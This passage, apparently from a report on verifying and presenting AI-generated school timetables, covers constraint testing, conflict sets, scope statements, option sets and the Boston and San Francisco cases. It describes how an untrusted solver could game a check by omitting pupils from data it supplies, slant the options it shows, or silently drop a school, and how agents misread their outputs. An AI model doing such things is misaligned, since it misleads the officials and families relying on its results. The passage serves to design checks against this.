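The three sample timetables detect most of these errors, but they can miss a rule that wrongly covers both middle schools. If the other middle school opens at 8:40 in all three samples, that rule still gives the right answer each time. The testers need a fourth timetable, with Everett at 8:40 and the other middle school at 7:50, which should pass.

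The last row shows why testers should also confirm that a rule excludes something. A writer might produce this formula when trying to bar Everett from both 7:50 and 8:40. Everett has only one start time, so it always avoids at least one of the two. The rule is therefore always true, and all 59,049 timetables pass. The correct version uses "and" and leaves 19,683. Counting does not find every error, since a rule with the wrong time has the same count as the right one. A rule may also exclude nothing new because another rule already covers it, as the state's limit for middle schools covers the Everett rule. Testers should therefore count each rule alone and together with the others. When there are too many options to count, they can ask a solver for one that breaks the new rule and satisfies all the rest. They can check that option directly, so they do not need to trust the solver that found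 it.

Confusing "and" with "or" in a constraint can do serious harm. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* used a medical guideline that calls for urgent treatment of a pregnant woman if either her systolic blood pressure is at least 160 or her diastolic pressure is at least 110. When the researchers wrote a version that required both, the verifier produced an example of a patient with one dangerous reading who would have gone untreated. The verifier could catch the error because the researchers had stated the safety property separately from the treatment rule. A district can copy this by having two people write an important constraint independently and then searching for a timetable that one version accepts and the other rejects.

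In the same study, testing a thousand random inputs per item revealed 93% of the violations overall, but only about 36% of those that required twelve conditions to coincide. A panel of three doctors, working on a smaller set of 30 items, found 16 of 20 violations by majority vote, but only one of the four that needed six conditions to coincide. Sampling is unnecessary in the ten-school case, because a computer can check all 59,049 timetables. For larger problems, a solver can search for a violation directly.

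### Results other than pass and fail

A check that can only return "pass" or "fail" has to force unclear cases into one of the two. Automated Reasoning checks, a product from Amazon Web Services (AWS), makes finer distinctions. It compares text written by a language model with a customer's rules, such as a company's parental leave policy. Language models first translate the text into formal logic, and a solver for logical formulas then compares the translation with the rules. The comparison is mathematically sound, but the translation may contain errors. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, part of the product's current documentation, lists seven possible results.

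| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| VALID | The rules prove the claim |
| INVALID | The claim contradicts the rules |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false, depending on facts not given |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The stated facts contradict each other or the rules, or the rules contradict each other |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The language models disagreed about what the text means |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text exceeded what the system can process |
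| NO_TRANSLATIONS | The system could not translate some or all of the text |

AWS's example is a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave. If a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about leave, the answer "you are eligible" is VALID. If the employee does not mention working full-time, the same answer is only SATISFIABLE. It is also SATISFIABLE for a full-time employee with six months' service, because the rule does not exclude anyone else. A writer who wants the check to reject that answer has to add that no one else is eligible.

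For ambiguous text, several models translate independently, and the customer sets how many translations must match. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong translations but more results marked ambiguous. AWS also recommends testing the rules with generated scenarios and, separately, the translation with sample questions and answers.

A school district can avoid most of the translation problem by requiring the solver to return a table of schools and times instead of prose. People then have to translate only the constraints, and they can do so before the search begins, when they have time to test the translation.

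Some claims remain undecided even after a correct translation. The verifier in *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* reports an abstention when it cannot settle a question, and never counts an abstention as proof of safety. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar third verdict, undecidable, for claims whose required evidence is missing or unresolved. For example, if a timetable's compliance depends on whether a school counts as rural and nobody has defined "rural", the check should return "undecided" and name the missing definition.

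Murphy, Babikian and Chechik (2026), in *Abductive Vibe Coding*, propose a way to hand undecided claims to people. They consider software written by an AI agent that they assume is entirely untrustworthy. The agent has to argue that its program is adequate by breaking that claim into a tree of smaller claims. Formal tools test whether the smaller claims imply the larger ones, and verify as many of the final claims, the leaves of the tree, as they can. Whatever the tools can't verify goes to the user as a checklist. If every item is true, the program is adequate.

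One example in the proposal is a program that flags suspicious bank accounts and must not give accusatory reasons. A formal tool can prove that the program only ever uses phrases from a fixed list of seven. A person then has to read only those seven to judge whether any are accusatory, which no formal tool can decide. In a constructed example, a district could do something similar for its preschools. A program cannot tell whether an early opening is workable, but it can list every preschool that would open at 7:50, so that an official knows which ones to call. The proposal describes work in progress and reports no results, so it is not yet known how well users handle such checklists. Users also have to judge some steps in the argument themselves, and an agent could make a weak step look convincing.

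### Running the check on trusted data

A check compares a timetable with the data supplied to it but does not verify the data themselves. In a constructed example, the district allows at most 2,400 pupils to start at once, and the solver also supplies the enrolment file. If the timetable has 2,406 pupils starting in the busiest slot, the solver could leave six of them out of the file. The timetable would then pass the check despite breaking the rule, even if the formula and arithmetic were correct.

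The district should therefore take enrolments and school types from its own register, in a file that the solver cannot change. A log from the solver is not a substitute. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, an agent's actions may leave no record outside its own log, and agents often record their own approvals. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the party under audit cannot establish that nothing is missing. A digital signature can show that nobody altered the log afterwards, but not that the log was complete when it was signed.

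The checking program should also use a fixed version of the constraints. AWS separates an editable draft of a customer's rules from numbered versions that nobody can change, so edits to the draft do not affect the version in use. For a timetable, the program should record the version of the constraints, the date of the data and the result for each constraint. If the reviewer then moves a school by hand, the program has to test the whole timetable again, because the earlier pass applies only to the timetable before the change.

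### When no timetable passes

Sometimes the constraints contradict each other. Suppose the district allows no more than 1,900 pupils to start at the same time. Three slots can then take at most 3 × 1,900 = 5,700 pupils, but the ten schools have 5,857, so no solver can find a timetable that meets the cap. The fullest slot in any timetable must have at least 1,953 pupils, because 5,857 divided by three is a little over 1,952.

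Dividing the pupils by three does not show which caps are possible, because the district cannot split a school between slots. The lowest peak among all 59,049 timetables is 1,987, so a cap of 1,960 is also impossible, though the division does not show this. A report that no timetable exists should include its grounds, because a solver stopping after a thousand attempts is much weaker evidence than a proof.

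The district also needs to know which constraints conflict. A *minimal conflicting set* is a group of constraints that no option can satisfy together, though some option could satisfy the rest if any one were dropped. For the cap of 1,900, the set contains the cap and the rule that every school has exactly one of the three permitted times. The limits for high schools and middle schools are not in the set, so changing them would not resolve the conflict.

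A cap of 2,300 produces a larger set. Suppose the district has this cap, the one-start-time rule, the state's limits for high schools and middle schools, and the Everett rule. No timetable satisfies all five. A program can find a minimal conflicting set by removing one constraint at a time:

1. It removes the Everett rule. There is still no solution, so it leaves the rule out.
2. It removes the limit for high schools. A timetable with a peak of 1,987 now exists, so it puts the limit back.
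3. It removes the limit for middle schools. Again a peak of 1,987 is possible, so it puts the limit back.
4. It removes the cap, which leaves 7,776 lawful timetables, so it puts the cap back.
5. It removes the one-start-time rule. Schools can now go without a start time, which makes the other constraints easy to meet, so it puts the rule back.

The second step works because the size of the peak depends on which schools start together, not on when each group starts. Two middle schools can be in at most two of the three groups, so the district can always give the 7:50 start to a group without a middle school.

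The program can then report the conflict in a form that officials can use. A constructed version might read:

> No timetable meets these four constraints together: every school has exactly one permitted start time; no high school starts before 8:30; no middle school starts before 8:00; no more than 2,300 pupils start at once. Any three can be met if the fourth is dropped. If the first three hold, the lowest possible cap is 2,317 pupils.

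Similarly, an IMPOSSIBLE result from AWS's product can list the rules that conflict with each other or with the stated facts, though AWS does not promise in its documentation that the list is minimal.

People should decide which constraint to relax, because some repairs are more acceptable than others. A program that counted broken constraints would treat all four alike, since dropping any one resolves the conflict. A program that minimised the peak would drop one of the state's limits, which brings the peak down to 1,987 but makes the timetable illegal. Dropping the one-start-time rule would let the solver leave a school out, as the agent in Drossman and colleagues' experiment did with McCoppin preschool. The district has authority over only some of these rules, and it will probably choose to raise the cap.

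Even then, a larger change may be better than the smallest one. A cap of 2,317 would be enough, but a cap of 2,406 would allow the much less disruptive timetable from the previous section. Officials may accept another 89 pupils in the busiest slot to get that timetable, or they may decide against it if each extra bus is expensive.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* describes four responses when a result departs from its target. People can try again, accept the result with a label, approve an amended target as a new version, or stop and list what is missing. Accepting a result that breaks a hard constraint, even with a label, would defeat the constraint's purpose, so the district should amend the constraint openly and record who approved the change. It should then search for conflicts again, because repairing one set of conflicting constraints may leave another.

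### Writing the scope statement

When a timetable passes, the reviewer needs to know exactly what the result covers. AWS's documentation gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to justify submitting homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the system may return VALID. The product would probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, but someone would have to read that list to catch the problem.

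A scope statement puts this information next to the result, where reviewers who might mistake a pass for general approval can see it. *Record Sufficiency* requires the record of a decision to state what it does not establish. The wording should also match the evidence. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* reserves "proved" for general proofs and exact certificates, and uses "checked on examples" for tests of particular cases. Testing one timetable, for example, does not prove that the constraints are well chosen.

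The following is an invented sample statement for the timetable with 2,406 pupils in its fullest slot, written as if the district had already raised the cap to 2,406.

> Timetable 3 passed the district's check on 2 March, under version 5 of the constraints. The program checked that every school starts at exactly one of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30; that no high school starts before 8:30 and no middle school before 8:00; and that no more than 2,406 pupils start at once. The fullest slot has exactly 2,406. The program took enrolments and school types from the district register of 1 February without verifying them. The register lists Lawton, a K–8 school, as an elementary school. The program did not check bus routes, siblings at different schools, after-school care, pupils' jobs or fairness between parts of the city, and it did not test whether a better timetable exists. One question is still open, because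 Ortega preschool would start at 7:50 and nobody has confirmed that it can staff the earlier opening.

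## How many passing options to show

Once several timetables have passed the check, the district has to decide whether to show the reviewer one, a short list, or all of them.

A reviewer who sees only one timetable can reject it for a reason that the constraints left out, but cannot tell whether a better one exists. *Balancing Optimality and Diversity* (Li and Zhu, 2024) describes a case from Atlanta, where the police were redrawing their patrol zones. An optimisation model found the plan that divided the workload most evenly, but the police rejected it because its boundaries cut off access to some highways.

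Showing all 7,776 lawful timetables in the ten-school case is impractical, because a reviewer would need about 130 hours to spend one minute on each. A short set avoids this problem and, under some conditions, leads to better choices than either the solver or the reviewer would make alone.

### Why a short set can beat both

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models a person and an algorithm choosing among n items together. The algorithm ranks all the items and passes its top k to the person, who picks the one they rank highest. If k = 1, the algorithm decides alone, and if k = n, the person does. The aim is to find the k that gives the highest chance of picking the best item.

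The model has four main assumptions:

- There is one true order of the items, which the person and the algorithm are both trying to find.
- Both make random errors, but rankings closer to the true order are more likely.
- Their errors are independent.
- The person cannot pick an item that the algorithm left out.

Donahue and colleagues mostly use the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, to describe the errors. If a ranking puts d pairs of items in the wrong order, its probability is proportional to e^(−φd). A larger φ means a more accurate ranker.

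They prove that if the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and k = 2, the two together pick the best item more often than either would alone. With three items and φ = 1, for example, the formula gives each a 66.5% chance alone and the pair a 69.3% chance.

Showing the reviewer the solver's top two options can lead to a better choice than either would make alone. Suppose timetable A is best, then B, then C. The solver ranks them C, A, B and the reviewer ranks them B, A, C, so each would choose wrongly alone. If the solver shows the reviewer only C and A, the reviewer can't choose B and correctly picks A over C.

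The reviewer can also spoil a correct answer by rejecting the best timetable when the solver ranked it first. To show that rescues outweigh these failures, Donahue and colleagues match each rescue with one failure by swapping the best timetable with the solver's first choice in both rankings. In the case above, the solver's ranking becomes A, C, B and the reviewer's becomes B, C, A, so the reviewer wrongly picks C.

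When k = 2, the swap removes exactly one error from the solver's ranking, which makes the failure more likely relative to the rescue. But it also adds at least one error to the reviewer's ranking, which makes the failure less likely by at least as much. So every rescue is at least as likely as its matching failure, and some are more likely.

This cancelling requires the solver and reviewer to be equally accurate, and the gain soon disappears if the solver is more accurate. When two of three items are shown, a reviewer with φ = 1.3 picks the best item 74.2% of the time alone and 74.3% with a solver whose φ is 1. If the values are swapped, the pair succeeds only 71.4% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the solver alone. The reviewer's accuracy matters more because the reviewer makes the final choice, while the solver only has to include the best item in the list.

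On this evidence, a solver that is much more accurate than its reviewer should choose alone, but only when both are estimating the same thing. A solver may predict bus numbers far better than any official and still have no information about whether a neighbourhood will accept an early start. The official can then be the better judge of the whole timetable.

### A worked example, and what happens when the reviewer follows the order

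In this constructed example, a solver ranks the best of three timetables first with probability 0.60, second with probability 0.25 and last with probability 0.15. The reviewer picks the better of two timetables 80% of the time. Working alone, the reviewer finds the best of three about 64% of the time, because they have to prefer it to both of the others.

| Who chooses | Calculation | Finds the best |
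|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 0.60 | 60% |
| Reviewer alone, from all three | 0.8 × 0.8 | 64% |
| Reviewer, from the solver's top two | 0.85 × 0.8 | 68% |
| Reviewer, from the top two, but simply taking the first half the time | 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.68 | 64% |

The gain of four percentage points depends on the reviewer's skill. A reviewer who picked the better of two timetables less than about 71% of the time would do worse than the solver alone. One who did so more than 85% of the time would do better seeing all three timetables, because the solver's list leaves out the best one in 15% of cases.

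The last row shows the effect of *anchoring*, in which the solver's ordering influences the reviewer's judgment. A reviewer who takes the first timetable half the time without comparing the two does no better than when working alone.

Donahue and colleagues find that anchoring can do more damage than this. In their model, a fully anchored person treats the algorithm's order as the true one and then makes random errors of their own around it. This adds errors but no knowledge that could correct the algorithm's ranking. Whenever the person is shown at least two items but not all of them, the pair does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate each of them is. With three items, two of them shown, and φ = 1 for both the person and the algorithm, success falls from 66.5% for the algorithm alone to 55.2% for the pair. In the constructed example, success cannot fall below the solver's 60%,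 because a reviewer who takes the first item adds no new errors.

Donahue and colleagues also simulated partial anchoring with five items. The person and algorithm together still did better than either alone when the anchoring was weak or the list was short. As the anchoring grew stronger, the best list length shrank, sometimes to a single item. A second model of ranking errors gave similar results. Showing a single item may be sensible with a trusted algorithm, but it would let an untrusted solver make the whole decision, subject only to the person's veto.

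Shuffling the options and hiding the solver's ranking helps only if it makes reviewers compare the options. In the constructed example, the first of two shuffled timetables is the best of the three only 42.5% of the time. A reviewer who still took the first one without looking half the time would succeed in about 55% of cases, compared with 64% if the list had kept the solver's order. Shuffling would match that 64% only if the reviewer took the first one without looking in fewer than about 16% of cases. It is safer to have reviewers write down what matters to them before they see any options, because Donahue and colleagues expect people to anchor on the algorithm's order if they see it before forming their own.

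### An experiment with 1,600 people

Donahue and colleagues tested their model with mathematics and simulations, not with people. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, 2025) tested a similar idea with people playing a game about fighting a wildfire. Each player saw a forest of 100 tiles, some burning. At each step, the player put out one burning tile, and the fire could spread from the others to adjacent healthy tiles. The game ended when nothing was burning, and the score was the number of healthy tiles left.

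An AI system that had trained on 150,000 simulated games rated every burning tile. The software then faded out the tiles with low ratings, and players could choose only from the rest. The researchers recruited 1,600 people online, who played ten games each.

A setting called ε controlled how many tiles a player could choose from. The software rescaled the ratings so that the best tile scored 1 and the worst scored 0, and kept every tile within ε of the best. With ε = 0.1, a tile rated 0.93 stayed available but one rated 0.85 did not. During a game, players therefore had several options when the AI system rated several tiles about equally, and only one when a single tile stood out. At ε = 1 players had a free choice, and at ε = 0 they almost always had to follow the AI system.

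At the best setting, players did 29.65% better on average than people with a free choice, and 2.31% better than the AI system playing alone. Results were based on how many tiles caught fire, so the players lost roughly 30% fewer tiles than people without help. The gain over the AI system is small, but notable because the system was already far better than unaided players. Both differences were statistically significant for settings between 0.08 and 0.12.

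To find the best setting with fewer games, Straitouri and colleagues designed a search that works in rounds:

1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two intervals.
2. Have people play some games at the midpoint of each interval, and average the results.
3. Discard any interval whose average is well below the best one.
4. Halve the remaining intervals and repeat, with more games at each midpoint.

The search can discard a whole interval after testing one point because a small change in ε changes the average result only slightly. The software ensures this by adding a small random boost to the rating of every tile except the best, so that tiles near the cut-off are sometimes in the set and sometimes out. When the researchers ran the search on data from the study, it came closer to the best setting than spreading the games evenly over 100 intervals did. The range of ε includes settings that allow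 a free choice and settings that allow almost none, so a well-tuned setting should do at least as well on average as either people or the AI system alone.

This kind of tuning needs many similar decisions with measurable results. A hospital that draws up nursing rosters every week might manage it for the outcomes it can measure, but a district that changes its school hours once in many years cannot. The researchers also acknowledge that the study covered only one simple game.

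A more serious limit for the design described here is that Straitouri and colleagues trained the AI system to pursue the players' own goal, which was to keep tiles from catching fire. When the software faded out a tile, the player therefore had good reason to think it was a poor choice. A reviewer has no such reason to think that the options an untrusted solver leaves out are poor ones, because the solver could choose the set to serve a different goal. The experiment is good evidence that an AI system with the right goal can help people by narrowing their options, but not that an untrusted solver should do the narrowing.

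### How quickly extra options stop helping

A district that cannot run experiments to choose how many options to show can still estimate the value of each extra option. Li and Zhu divide an option's value into a part that a model can measure and a remainder that only the decision-maker can judge. They consider options that score about equally on the measured part, so the benefit of showing several comes from the chance that the decision-maker will especially like one of them.

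The table shows how many standard deviations above average the best option in a set is likely to be if the reviewer's opinions of the remainder follow a normal distribution. The middle column is for options where the reviewer's opinions are independent of each other. The last column is for near-duplicates, where the opinions of any two options have a correlation of 0.9.

| Options shown | Unrelated options | Near-duplicates |
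|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.59 |

The first five unrelated options bring a gain of 1.16 standard deviations, and the next five add only 0.38. Li and Zhu prove that returns diminish more generally, and that the gain from m options never exceeds √(2 ln m) standard deviations.

Their calculation assumes that the reviewer always recognises the best option in the set. Reviewers make mistakes and get tired, so the ideal set is probably smaller than the table suggests. About five timetables seems a reasonable starting point for the ten schools, though this is a judgment, not an experimental result.

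The last column shows that variety matters more than number. Twenty near-duplicates are worth about as much as two unrelated options and take far longer to read. A solver that lists its highest-scoring timetables tends to produce near-duplicates. If all three times are open to every school, each timetable differs from 20 others at only one school. When that school is a small preschool, the two scores will often be almost the same.

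### Finding options that are good but different

Planners have a family of methods for this problem, named after the paper *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Brill, Chang and Hopkins, 1982). The paper pointed out that a planning problem often has many very different solutions that score almost equally on everything in the model, and that some of them may be much better than others on issues the model leaves out.

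*ORACLE* (2025), a paper on energy systems, sets out the procedure that most of these methods follow. Adapted to timetables, it has four steps:

1. Find the best achievable value of a measure, such as the lowest peak.
2. Decide how much worse than this an option may be, and add that limit to the hard constraints for the search.
3. Drop the original aim and search for something else, such as a timetable that differs from the previous ones at as many schools as possible.
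4. Repeat with a different aim each time.

For the ten schools, the lowest lawful peak is 2,317 pupils. A 10% margin would admit any lawful timetable with a peak of up to 2,548, including the one from earlier sections with a peak of 2,406. The solver could then look for a timetable within that limit that gives as many schools as possible a different start time. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) uses a 10% margin for the cost of importing fuels, but there is no reason to assume that figure is right for a school district.

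Small differences in score often mean little. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) points out that the gap between near-optimal solutions can be much smaller than the uncertainty in the problem. For example, a timetable with a 4% higher peak may cost no more to run.

A 10% margin on the peak would still exclude the lawful timetable closest to present hours, because its peak of 4,393 is about 90% above the minimum. A reviewer who cares most about disruption would not see it. Officials should therefore set the margin themselves and repeat the procedure with the average change as the starting measure.

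When two or more measures matter, the district can also use the *Pareto frontier*. A timetable is on the frontier if no other timetable is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The timetable with an average change of 17.5 minutes and a peak of 4,393 is on the frontier, and so is the one with 45.5 minutes and 2,406. Each is better than the other on one measure. A third timetable with an average change of 50 minutes and a peak of 2,450 would not be on the frontier, because the second is better on both measures.

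In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, Brill (1979) warned against hiding options like that third timetable, because the best plan may lie off the frontier if the model omits something important. For example, the third timetable might be the only one that lets families with children at two schools make a single trip. An option set should therefore include some timetables close to the frontier as well as some on it.

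### Which differences matter to the reviewer

A program can count how many schools have different hours in two timetables, but the count may not reflect what the reviewer cares about. The reviewer may find two timetables equally acceptable even though they differ at four schools, but choose between two others because of a change at one preschool. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) makes the same criticism of energy planning, where structurally very different alternatives do not necessarily reflect what the people affected want.

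Li and Zhu therefore treat two options as near-duplicates if the reviewer would probably have the same opinion of both, however different they look. Which set is best then depends on how those opinions vary:

- If similar timetables get similar opinions, the set should concentrate on the extremes, because the reviewer's view of those largely predicts their view of anything in between.
- If small changes can alter an opinion, the set should also include timetables from the middle of the range.
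- If timetables fall into distinct types and there is no reason to favour any of them, each type should get an equal share of the set.

They tested a method based on this idea on a problem of packing valuable items into a bag of limited capacity, with 20 options per set. On average, the best option in the set fell short of the ideal choice by 0.05, compared with 0.42 for a method that maximised the distance between options and 0.70 for plain optimisation. However, they simulated the preferences with the same kind of statistical model that their method assumes, which probably made its results look better.

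In Atlanta, the method produced several ways of grouping 78 areas into six patrol zones. The four plans Li and Zhu present roughly halved the variance in workload, from 16.77 to between 7.99 and 8.73, and one of them resembled the plan the police had adopted. This is encouraging, but Li and Zhu had no data on what the police thought of the other plans.

A district is unlikely to have a statistical model of its reviewers' opinions, but it can ask them which differences matter and choose the set accordingly. In a hypothetical example, a set of five might contain the timetable closest to current hours, one with the lowest lawful peak, the compromise with a peak of 2,406, one with a similar peak that differs from the compromise at as many schools as possible, and one that keeps every preschool away from 7:50. If the reviewer considers two of these interchangeable, the district can replace one.

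## Presenting the remaining choice so that people can explore it

A varied set of options helps only if the reviewer can see how each timetable would affect the people who have to live with it, which a list of start times alone doesn't show. The reviewer also needs to see how the options differ and what the check did not cover, and needs a way to request an option that is not on the list.

### What to put in front of the reviewer

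Consequences should appear in units people already use. A program can work with "pupils in the fullest slot", but a school board budgets in buses and dollars, and a parent thinks about when to leave home, when the school day ends and how far apart two children's schools start. Familiar units can be less accurate. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* that many weather apps show humidity because people know how to read it, although the dew point is a better guide to discomfort.

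A display should also make the differences between options easy to find. The table compares two lawful timetables from earlier sections.

| | Closest to present hours | Compromise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils in the fullest slot | 4,393 | 2,406 | 1,987 fewer |
| Average change from present hours | 17.5 minutes | 45.5 minutes | 28 minutes more |
| Lawton (now 9:30) | 9:30 | 7:50 | 100 minutes earlier |
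| Everett (now 8:00) | 8:40 | 8:40 | None |

Everett opens at the same time in both timetables, so the display could leave it out of this comparison. In a district with a hundred schools, omitting the schools that don't differ would save a lot of reading. Each option also needs its own scope statement, because the open questions differ. For example, only timetables that open Ortega preschool at 7:50 depend on whether it can staff an early opening.

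A reviewer may then ask what would happen if Lawton stayed at 9:30. The solver can add this as a temporary condition and search again, and the check tests the new timetable like any other. Such a request may add conditions but may not loosen a hard constraint. If no timetable satisfies the request, the reviewer should learn why. One of the AI agents tested by Drossman and colleagues reported that it could not keep Everett at 9:30 and bring the average change below 16 minutes. It offered to relax the limit, try Everett at 8:40 or protect only certain schools from disruption.

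A fixed program, not the solver, should produce the display from the timetable that passed the formal checks. When Drossman and colleagues gave agents the optimiser's raw variables, the agents occasionally misread them and presented a plausible timetable that the optimiser had not produced. The stakeholder then gave feedback on the wrong timetable.

### Boston's optimised timetable

In 2017, Boston's school district held an open competition to redesign its school transport, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. The team included Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, who later worked on San Francisco's school hours. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) gives the fullest account of what followed. The district wanted to start high schools later, get younger children home before dark, cut costs and spread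 good start times more fairly. The team's algorithm took about thirty minutes to do work that had taken weeks.

By these measures the new timetable was a success. The most desirable start times were between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the old timetable, white pupils were the only major group for whom that slot was the most common, and only 39% of them had it. Under the new one, about 54% of pupils in every major racial and ethnic group would have had it. It could also have saved up to $15 million.

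These gains required new hours at 105 of the district's 125 schools, a figure from the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). Officials said they had to start elementary schools earlier to limit transport costs, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017). Some families faced a change in start time from 9:30 to 7:15. Parents objected to lost sleep and to paying for more after-school care. Those with children of different ages faced a 90-minute morning routine and up to three bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and about 80 people testified against the plan.

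The MIT team noticed that most of the critics came from wealthier parts of the city. But the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, arguing that lower-income households had less flexibility and would struggle to adjust. The fairness figures measured how many pupils would get a desirable slot, but not how hard the change would be for each family.

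UVA Darden's *Optimization for school schedules* recounts that Boston's school committee approved the timetable unanimously and the district shelved it two weeks later. In a letter quoted in WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*, the superintendent, Tommy Chang, wrote that the new hours would support academic success but disrupt families more than the district had intended. But the district kept the algorithm's bus routing, which eliminated close to 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year.

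Boston held seventeen community meetings and did other outreach, reaching about 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff. But according to The Regulatory Review, the consultation did not make clear how the new start times would change pupils' days, and families had no chance to experiment with the model. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* describes an interactive *Boston Globe* article that let readers see the trade-offs in September 2018, nine months after the plan was abandoned.

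The Regulatory Review accepts that too many families may have found the change unacceptable no matter how it was explained. The team could have rerun the algorithm with more weight on keeping current hours, but the result would have been less equitable. If families had explored the model earlier, the city could at least have debated that trade-off before the vote.

### San Francisco's spreadsheet

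San Francisco's school district contacted Delarue in December 2020, when its schools could start at as many as 18 different times. He, Zhen Lian and Martin set out to find timetables with acceptable bus costs, instead of a single best one. According to UVA Darden, the researchers used a much simpler estimate of transport costs than in Boston, so the computer could produce a timetable in tens of seconds. They narrowed more than a septillion (1 followed by 24 zeros) possibilities to a few thousand good ones. Officials then ticked boxes in a Google spreadsheet to set constraints, and the tool gave them the best remaining options.

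The researchers built the tool because of a simple model of two teams with different expertise. If officials must wait for researchers to test each idea, and researchers must wait for officials to react, both lose time. In the model, making the teams less dependent on each other helps more than making either one faster. An official with a spreadsheet can also try a doubtful idea and drop it without defending it in a meeting.

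The district had new hours by April 2021, and they took effect when pupils returned to classrooms that August. The change saved nearly $5.5 million a year on transport. It also aligned the end of the day at many nearby elementary schools so that their teachers could train together. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* counts all 133 schools as changing in 2021, but a district notice (SFUSD 2022) lists three K–8 schools that would not move to 9:30 until autumn 2022.

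The same paper cites a 2022 survey of about 27,000 parents and staff as evidence that the approach worked, and INFORMS reports that a majority approved of the changes. Far fewer people may have answered the survey. A student poster about it, Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), counts 6,304 responses, 531 of which left the satisfaction question blank. If 27,000 is the number of people invited, about 23% responded. That would fit the poster's finding that response rates at most schools ranged from 10% to almost 50%, but the published sources do not confirm it.

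Average satisfaction was 3.26 on the poster's five-point scale, where 3 is neutral. Parents whose school got their first-choice time averaged 4.09, those with their second choice 2.73 and those with their third 1.84. After adjusting for differences between schools, satisfaction was 0.031 points lower for each extra minute of delay, or nearly a full point lower for half an hour. The district surveyed only elementary and K–8 communities, so the results exclude the high-school families for whom California had passed the law.

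### What the two cities cannot prove

San Francisco's officials could explore the options, but that may not be why the city succeeded where Boston failed, because the cities differed in other ways. San Francisco had to comply with a state law by autumn 2022, while Boston had chosen to act. San Francisco's pupils were learning online when the district planned the change, so families had already lost their usual routines, which Delarue called a clean slate. San Francisco's earliest start was 7:50, compared with 7:15 for some Boston schools. The researchers had also learned from Boston's failure. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap in outcomes, and neither city tried both approaches.

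Sources also differ on who used the San Francisco tools. UVA Darden and INFORMS describe policymakers and district leaders, while Drossman and colleagues include principals and parents. If officials were the main users, most San Francisco families may have had little more chance to explore than Boston's did. The tool might then have helped because officials used it to find a less disruptive timetable, which parents could accept without exploring the options themselves. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations because it asked people about their new hours, not about the spreadsheet.

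The San Francisco case shows that officials in a large district can work this way and reach a decision in about four months, but it doesn't show how much the exploring itself contributed.

### Exploring by conversation

Drossman and colleagues tested exploration by using language models to simulate 436 stakeholders in the ten-school problem, including parents, principals, administrators and transport coordinators. Each had a hidden scoring rule with three parts: the start time at one school, a limit on the number of pupils in the fullest slot, and a limit on the average change from present hours.

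In a constructed example, a principal scores timetables on three criteria. Everett's start time has a weight of 0.5, with full credit for 9:30 and half credit for 8:40. Keeping the fullest slot to at most 2,500 pupils has a weight of 0.3, and keeping the average change to at most 40 minutes has a weight of 0.2. The compromise timetable scores 0.25 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.55, and the timetable closest to present hours scores 0.25 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.45. The principal would not tell the agent these numbers. They might say only that mornings are hard for Everett's families, and the agent would have to work out what to change.

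When an agent could reply only once, 16.7% of the stakeholders got a timetable with the highest score available to them, compared with 65.1% after a full conversation. Some of the gap could have come from stakeholders holding information back, so the researchers told them to put everything relevant in a single message, but this raised the success rate only to 26.3%. A stakeholder might ask for a later start and mention crowding only after seeing a timetable that put too many pupils in one slot.

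These figures describe one of the eight agents in the study, which covered 3,488 conversations. This agent's small set of fixed tools kept it from breaking the problem's basic rule. With the same language model, GPT-4.1, an agent that resembled an ordinary chatbot and wrote its own code succeeded in 31.4% of conversations. With the newer GPT-5, the code-writing agent succeeded in 44.7%, while the agent with fixed tools stayed about level at 63.3%. Both models are now old, and the advantage of the fixed tools may have narrowed further.

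The percentages do not carry over to people. The simulated stakeholders had a tool that told them when a timetable was the best they could get. No parent has such a tool, so a real person might settle too early or keep asking after reaching the best available option. Some versions of the tool also explained which goals a timetable had missed. Among stakeholders who expressed themselves vaguely, 69.7% succeeded with these explanations, compared with 44.0% with only a yes or no. The simulated stakeholders also had fixed goals and did not have to agree with anyone else, whereas people change their minds and a district has to reconcile many people's goals.

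The agents' mistakes are more likely to carry over to real users, since an agent can misread its own output or drop a constraint whoever it is talking to. Several rounds would probably help real users too, though perhaps by a different amount, because they also discover some of what they want only when they see a concrete timetable.

### Moving between radiotherapy plans

Experts have explored this kind of choice in radiotherapy planning. A treatment machine aims radiation at a tumour from several directions, and a plan sets the strength of each part of each beam. Hard constraints limit the dose to healthy tissue, for example to 45 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) in the spinal cord. Within those limits, sparing one organ often means giving another a higher dose, and the right balance depends on the patient.

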